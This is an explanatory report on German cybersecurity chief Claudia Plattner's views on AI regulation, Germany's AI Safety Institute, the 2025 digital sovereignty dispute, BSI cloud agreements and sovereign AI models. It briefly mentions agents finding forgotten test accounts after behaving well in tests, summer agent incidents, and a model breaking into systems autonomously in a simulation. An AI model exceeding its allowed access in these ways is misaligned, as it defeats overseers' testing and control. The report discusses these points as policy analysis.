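The BSI welcomed the bill. Under it, the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates electricity and telecoms, supervises the market and acts as the central point of contact. The BSI contributes technical expertise. For example, it passes on suspected cases of poor cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, and the two agencies jointly write binding requirements for testing these systems. The BSI called this cooperation the core of the bill. The BSI can also join a coordination centre that helps supervisors with difficult technical decisions, and it works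 on European standards.

The BSI becomes the "notifying authority" for high-risk biometric systems, which recognise people by features such as their faces or fingerprints. In this role, it authorises the organisations that assess whether such systems comply with the AI Act. For example, if a company sells face recognition that picks out banned fans at a football stadium, the product may have to be examined by an organisation that the BSI has already authorised.

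The BSI sounds quite satisfied in the statement, especially compared with the list of demands about its own powers that it had sent parliament five months earlier. Its main wish was for supervision under the new law to fit smoothly with supervision under the Cyber Resilience Act. The statement does not discuss agents. Anthropic presented Mythos two weeks later, and the agent incidents followed in the summer, so the agency's satisfaction in March doesn't contradict its president's impatience in October.

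The German law also does little about the companies she criticised, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises the most powerful general-purpose models. The Federal Network Agency is meant to promote AI as well as supervise it. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes an advice desk for companies and a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled setting in which firms, smaller ones in particular, can develop and test AI systems with the regulator's help.

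### Whether Plattner has changed her mind

In February 2025 Plattner sat on a panel at the Munich Security Conference with Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, Kent Walker of Google and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. According to BSI's summary, *Munich Security Conference* (2025), she emphasised that legal regulation of AI must not hinder progress and innovation. Her October 2026 interview looks like a reversal of that position.

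The press office wrote that summary, however. In the BSI's direct quotations, Plattner called for a good balance and "an effective regulatory framework" that would let society benefit from advances in AI. She warned that countries that failed to use new technology would face economic decline and then serious social problems. This warning against bad regulation is consistent with what she said in the *Spiegel* interview.

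One of her earlier proposals is even closer to the new one. In an interview reported in Aussiedlerbote's *Hundreds of cyberattacks on government networks every day*, she worried that AI was making it harder to trust what people see and hear, and suggested a technical signature for authentic videos. Viewers might see it as "a small green checkmark in the corner of a video", so they would know the chancellor had really spoken. She wanted the operators of browsers, social networks and mobile operating systems to build the technology, and politicians to provide the legal framework.

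In simplified terms, the chancellery's software calculates a short fingerprint of the video file and signs it with a secret key. The viewer's browser recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered even a single frame, the fingerprints differ and the checkmark disappears. One practical difficulty is that social networks compress videos, which changes the file even when nobody has tampered with it.

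The AI Act's labelling rules require certain artificial content to carry a mark, while Plattner wants to mark genuine videos. Her idea is the better defence against deliberate fraud, because a forger will leave out a mark that identifies a fake. But it has the same weakness as her credential for agents. As long as most genuine videos are unsigned and most honest agents don't identify themselves to websites, a missing signature or credential doesn't show that a video is fake or a visitor is dishonest.

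In both cases she first asks where something comes from, then wants industry to provide a technical answer and lawmakers to back it. The October demand seems to build on this approach. It extends the idea from videos to agents and adds an inspecting body and the threat of liability. Her tone has also hardened. In Munich she talked mostly about what a country loses by being slow to use AI, and in October about what manufacturers owe the people their products harm.

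### Who would check the rules

In her reported remarks, Plattner does not name a body that should check compliance. Less than two months earlier, Germany had opened an institute for AI security in which her agency plays a large part, but the institute cannot currently check compliance.

In June 2026, the government's Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided to found the institute. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is to bring together Germany's capacity to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern AI models, and to exchange findings with foreign institutes. The article adds that the BSI had done this work until then. The institute started in Berlin on 31 August without a photo call or much ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*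 (2026).

In its first phase, Germany's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a "virtual" core of staff and expertise from existing agencies, according to famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). The digital and interior ministries set it up together, and the BSI handles cybersecurity, according to Invest in Berlin, the city's business promotion service. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes AISI's mandate as purely non-regulatory and separate from the enforcement work of the AI Office and the national supervisors. AISI can study a model and warn the government that it is dangerous, but it can't order the developer to change it.

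A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to people who can't fine it. Britain's institute, which is not a regulator either, tested Mythos when the BSI could not. If the German institute gets similar access, Plattner's next warning could rest on her own staff's tests. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill to inspect their models is a poor fit for the body she described in October.

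The industry association Bitkom welcomed the decision. Its board-level spokeswoman, Susanne Dehmel, said that Germany was drawing level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France (Bitkom, 2026). But the association wants a more robust institution than a virtual core. Bitkom's position paper *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for a legal basis that would exempt the institute from the rule against paying staff of publicly funded bodies more than comparable federal employees. The legal basis should also eventually give the institute access to classified information.

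The argument about pay is convincing, because someone who can find dangerous abilities in a new model can earn far more at the company that built it, and the BSI has complained of a shortage of specialists for years. Bitkom also wants one ministry clearly in charge, preferably the Digital Ministry, so that the institute can decide quickly. It warns against duplicating the work of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The institute would be separate from those two agencies but still answer to the government, and it would reduce the Interior Ministry's influence. Bitkom has its own interest here, since its members include technology companies whose models the institute might examine.

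Whoever checks compliance will need agreed tests. While the AI Act was still a draft, the BSI pointed out that suitable criteria, methods and tools for proving compliance did not yet exist. It favoured general security standards for all AI applications, plus additional ones for particular industries. In April 2024, Plattner listed developing such tests among her agency's tasks, and the German law now requires the BSI and the Federal Network Agency to write some of them together.

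The TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, wants to make independent tests of powerful AI compulsory. Nine days before the reports of Plattner's interview, TÜV-Verband's *KI-Agenten* (2026) presented a study with the BSI in which 84 percent of respondents feared wrong decisions based on false information. The association's members would earn money from compulsory tests, so what they propose to test deserves a careful look. A laboratory can test a chatbot by asking it a thousand questions and counting the bad answers. Agents are harder to test, because an agent may behave well for a thousand tasks and then find a forgotten test account.

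## The 2025 dispute over digital sovereignty

Many of the AI companies Plattner criticised in October 2026 are American, and German authorities and businesses rely on American companies for much more than AI. That dependence had already caused her trouble in 2025, in a dispute over digital sovereignty, the ability of a state and its organisations to use and control digital technology without being at the mercy of foreign suppliers or governments. In August 2025 German media reported that she considered digital sovereignty out of reach for now, but she denied having said so.

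### What Plattner said and what dpa reported

On 12 August 2025, the news agency dpa published an interview with Plattner under a headline that translates as "BSI president: digital sovereignty unattainable for Germany for now", and several large newspapers ran the story. Plattner said that the big American technology companies were about ten years ahead in investment and that it was unrealistic to think Germany could do everything itself in the short term. Because Germany depended on foreign products, she said, the BSI had to concentrate on controls that would make them as safe as possible. Miriam Seyffarth of the Open Source Business Alliance (OSBA), an association of companies that work with open-source software, recounts the affair in *Digitale Souveränität* (2026), an issue of the journal FIfF-Kommunikation to which Plattner also contributed.

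The headline was dpa's wording, not Plattner's. It was a roughly fair summary of what she had said if sovereignty means managing without foreign suppliers. But Plattner uses the word to mean having a choice of trustworthy products, which a country can have long before it can make everything itself.

Later in August, Plattner gave dpa a second interview and rejected reports that the BSI considered Europe's digital sovereignty unattainable. "I never said that," she said, according to heise online's *Digital dependency*. The reported quotations don't contradict her, but she was denying a stronger claim than dpa had made, because the headline had included the words "for now". A summary on the news site netzpolitik.org's page *Open Source Business Alliance* described her as backpedalling, but her position had hardly changed. In December she restated it, writing that a full and sudden switch to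 German and European products was "currently impossible".

On 25 August about 60 organisations, companies and individuals critical of Plattner's position signed the Open Source Business Alliance's open letter, *Digitale Souveränität für Deutschland und Europa ist möglich!* (2025). They agreed with her that Germany depended on American suppliers in key areas and needed more control in the short term. But they called the "ten years ahead" remark a marketing narrative that politicians often use to put off buying European products. They argued that Germany could end many dependencies quickly if public tenders considered existing European products. Most signatories sell such products, but they also included the digital minister of Schleswig-Holstein and the heads of three working groups of the German Informatics Society (GI), the professional association of computer scientists.

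Plattner replied the next day. The letter had listed fields with working open-source alternatives, such as cloud services, office communication and AI. According to heise online's *Open source providers*, she listed different products, including mobile operating systems, network technology and components for the energy sector. So the two sides were partly arguing about different products. A town hall can replace its video conferencing software fairly easily but will struggle to find a European operating system for its staff's phones. The OSBA's argument was weakest on AI, where Europe has far fewer alternatives than in office software.

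She also invited the signatories to talk, and in early November she met the OSBA's chairman, Peter Ganten. Seyffarth describes the meeting as constructive.

### The dual strategy

Plattner's answer to the problem is what she calls a dual strategy of strengthening European suppliers while making foreign products safe to use. She and Florian Seiller, who works on strategy at the BSI, describe it most fully in *Achieving digital sovereignty faster*, an article of 15 December 2025 for Atlantik-Brücke, an association that promotes German-American relations.

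They believe European suppliers often struggle less with research than with getting a product to market. They therefore want more investment in German and European programmes and more help for developers to turn prototypes into competitive products. The BSI's contribution is mostly security work. For example, it has approved a special version of the messenger Wire for the federal administration, including for documents at the lowest classification level.

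The half of the strategy that covers foreign products relies on what Plattner calls control layers, technical safeguards in or around a product that leave the customer in charge of the data and the operation. Some of these safeguards don't exist yet. Plattner and Seiller admit that control layers still require extensive research and development, and six months later Plattner wrote in FIfF-Kommunikation that some of the basic research remained to be done.

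Plattner sorts technologies into three groups: those Germany can simply buy, those in which Europe should aim for world-class products of its own, and foreign ones to keep for now but secure. In her reply to the OSBA, she said the European products should get the biggest commitment, including money. Much of her disagreement with the OSBA is about which products belong in which group.

### What the technical controls can and cannot do

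Suppose a town's youth welfare office stores its case files with an American cloud provider in a Frankfurt data centre, and the provider encrypts the files and holds the keys. The encryption makes a stolen disk useless to a thief, but an American court can still get the files because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, obliges providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever the servers are.

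The office could instead encrypt each file itself and keep the keys on a machine in the town hall. If the provider then received an American order, it could hand over only unreadable data. Plattner makes this argument in her FIfF article. It works well for storage but less well when the provider's software has to search or edit the files, because the software normally needs them in readable form, at least briefly. The provider can also see who logs in and when.

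Isolated operation goes further. A German company runs the American software in its own data centre, cut off from the provider's network, so nobody in America can read the files remotely or suddenly switch the service off. Microsoft's cloud software is undergoing such a test on the infrastructure of Delos, a German operator, and heise online expected results by the end of 2026.

But the software still needs updates from the American manufacturer. The German operator can examine an update before installing it, though it can't check millions of lines of code for a well-hidden back door. If the updates stop, the service keeps running, but known flaws accumulate. That used to be tolerable for a few months, but attackers now exploit newly published flaws within weeks, so the office would soon have to either use an unsafe system or go without one.

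In an ordinary cloud, the provider can also simply end the service, and the office would then hold perfectly good keys to files it can't reach. Wehnes (2026), a computer scientist in Würzburg and one of the GI working-group heads who signed the open letter, lists three cases in a slide presentation:

- Microsoft blocked the e-mail accounts of the chief prosecutor and judges at the International Criminal Court after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft denies having suspended its services to the court.
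- Nayara Energy, an Indian refinery company with 4,500 employees and 6,500 filling stations, lost all its Microsoft services for a week. In this case the sanctions were European.
- Amsterdam Trade Bank lost access to its own data and went bankrupt. The bank was itself under sanctions, so the loss of its data was probably not the only cause.

The best protection against withdrawal is a second copy of the data with another supplier and a rehearsed plan for switching to that supplier. A small youth welfare office is unlikely to have either.

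### The agreements with cloud providers

The BSI has made cooperation agreements with several large cloud companies, and these angered the critics more than the interview did.

The agreement with Google dates from February 2025. The BSI is investigating whether government agencies could use Google's cloud services and what encryption that would require. It wanted an answer by 2026.

The BSI is working with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on how to transfer standards and testing procedures from local data centres to the cloud. Sources differ on the status of this partnership. In 2025, Heise online described the work as under way. In 2026, Seyffarth still called the cooperation "planned", although CloudComputing-Insider's *Bundesamt für Sicherheit i.d.Informationstechnik* had listed a critical article about it in January.

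Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the group that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, is the European counterpart. In March 2025 the BSI announced that it planned to cooperate with the company. CloudComputing-Insider reported the partnership on 16 February 2026, and two days later reported that the BSI and Schwarz Digits were developing a cloud for classified material.

The public accounts describe the purpose of these agreements more fully than each side's obligations. Broadly, the BSI contributes its security requirements and testing, and the companies let it see how their technology works. Plattner writes that the agreements with German and European providers allow her staff to look deep into the source code. For the American companies, she claims only a "profound technical understanding" of their services. None of the accounts mentions a promise by the BSI to buy anything.

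### Whether the agreements deepen dependence

*BSI Declares Germany's Digital Sovereignty Unattainable, Urges Technical Controls*, published by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that the GI criticised the Google agreement because of the CLOUD Act. Google has to obey American law whatever it agrees with a German agency. Plattner replies that external key management prevents the provider from reading the data. This largely answers the objection for archives and backups. The objection still holds for everyday office work in the cloud, where the provider's software handles readable documents, until somebody builds control layers that work there too.

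Seyffarth mainly worries that officials choosing a cloud service may take the BSI's cooperation agreement with Google as a seal of approval, even though the BSI doesn't intend it as one. Smaller European suppliers without such an agreement would then look riskier, sell less and have less money to improve their products, and the BSI could go on saying that there are too few alternatives. Her argument has some support, since Google had its agreement about a year before Schwarz Digits.

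When heise online asked whether the agreements would make it harder to leave the American providers, Plattner answered, "On the contrary." She said the BSI could use what it learned about how their services work to prepare well-founded plans for moving away, and carry them out if necessary. Customers could change provider quickly, she added, if there were common security requirements and high demands on interoperability.

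This argument has some merit, because an agency that doesn't know which of Google's functions its software uses can't plan to replace them. But such a plan is of little use without another supplier to move to, and the BSI's knowledge doesn't create one. Companies that profit from keeping their customers have little reason to make leaving easy, so the state would have to insist on open interfaces in its tenders, as Achim Weiß, the head of the German cloud company Ionos, suggests. Weiß admits that European offers are far from replacing everything, but he thinks they are good enough for ordinary business use, and Ionos would benefit if more customers agreed.

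Plattner also points out that the BSI doesn't decide what other authorities buy, but its judgements influence them, and it does buy things for itself. Early in 2026 it opened a portal, which runs on AWS, where nearly 30,000 companies and authorities have to register under the new security law. According to the portal's privacy notice, users' IP addresses may reach the United States. This seems the most damaging of the critics' examples, because the BSI could have chosen a European supplier.

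The underlying disagreement is over what sovereignty means. Plattner stresses having options, while the OSBA asks whether an authority can independently check, shape and replace its systems. The OSBA's definition follows that of the IT Planning Council, the body in which the federal government and the states coordinate their IT. An American cloud gives authorities another option, but by the OSBA's standard it doesn't add to their sovereignty, because customers can't inspect or change its closed code.

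The difference is easy to see in *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe*, a July 2026 paper that Plattner wrote with Fritzi Köhler-Geib of the Bundesbank's executive board and Hesse's digital minister, Kristina Sinemus. They score their proposals from one to five for feasibility and for impact on digital sovereignty. A European framework contract through which all public institutions could use European cloud providers gets a five for impact. The same contract with two or three American providers gets a four, though few people in the OSBA would give it more than a one.

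The BSI has also published C3A, a set of criteria for judging how independently a customer can use a cloud service. Providers can have an auditor confirm that they meet the criteria, and customers can choose the ones that matter for their own data. This should help with the seal-of-approval problem, because a buyer could compare Google and Ionos against the same criteria. However, Heise online raises the awkward possibility that Chinese providers will ask for the same treatment if technical safeguards make American clouds acceptable.

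### Why AI models are the harder case

Plattner and Seiller are more pessimistic about AI than about the cloud. A few American and Chinese companies control the most advanced generative models and the data centres that run them. These companies mostly license their models restrictively or offer them only through the cloud. Few companies make the necessary chips. Plattner and Seiller conclude that Europe must do more to promote its own AI.

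Suppose the youth welfare office now wants an AI model to summarise its case files. The model has to read a file to summarise it, so the keys in the town hall no longer protect the contents. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large language models. Isolated operation would help, but the developer would have to hand over a copy of the model, and few companies would hand over their best one. The office could instead download an open model and run it on its own machines, where nobody can withdraw it. The best open models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, but that hardly matters for summaries.

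A European AI model for cyber defence has to be nearly as good as the foreign model it replaces, which is a much higher standard than a European cloud provider has to meet. A file is the same whether Amazon or Ionos stores it, but AI models can differ greatly in which flaws they find. If attackers have the stronger model, they may find flaws that the defenders' model misses.

A foreign company or government can also decide who may use the strongest models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos and the US government did with Claude Fable 5. In her 2026 article, Plattner asks again how long such tools will stay on the open market. She discusses this under "cyber dominance", her term for manufacturers' lasting access to their customers' systems and data. The term doesn't fit very well here, because the danger is that customers lose access to the manufacturer's product.

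AI hacking tools also advanced faster than she expected. In December 2025, Plattner and Seiller wrote that AI tools able to break into IT systems entirely on their own did not yet exist. Four months later, Mythos did so in the British simulation.

The German AI association, KI Bundesverband, which represents more than 600 companies, responded with a letter on 7 May 2026. In it, Rothe, Abbou, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*, complained that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable picture of their abilities. They called dependence on other countries for security-critical models strategically unacceptable. They asked for:

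- European AI systems for detecting, analysing and repelling attacks made with AI
- a place for AI models, both as targets and as tools of attack, in the BSI's basic security standards and the national cybersecurity strategy
- a national task force of experts from business, research and the security agencies
- public money for research that tests AI models by attacking them

The association sent the letter to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and nine ministries, according to its lobby register entry, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (KI Bundesverband, 2026). The association's members would presumably build many of these systems, and the letter includes neither a price nor a date. The first demand is more modest than it sounds, because a company could use an open model to build a system that detects network intruders, without training a new one. Only searching source code for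 unknown flaws before attackers find them requires a model close to the best.

Köhler-Geib and colleagues call for a second European "frontier" model, meaning one that competes with the world's strongest, from a company they nickname "AI Airbus" after the aircraft manufacturer. Two to four countries would each contribute an experienced company and starting capital, the EU would pay the new company to develop the model, and the company would get special status in public procurement. They rate the proposal's impact at five out of five and its feasibility at three. Among the individual steps, they give choosing the countries a five for ease and the paid EU contract a two.
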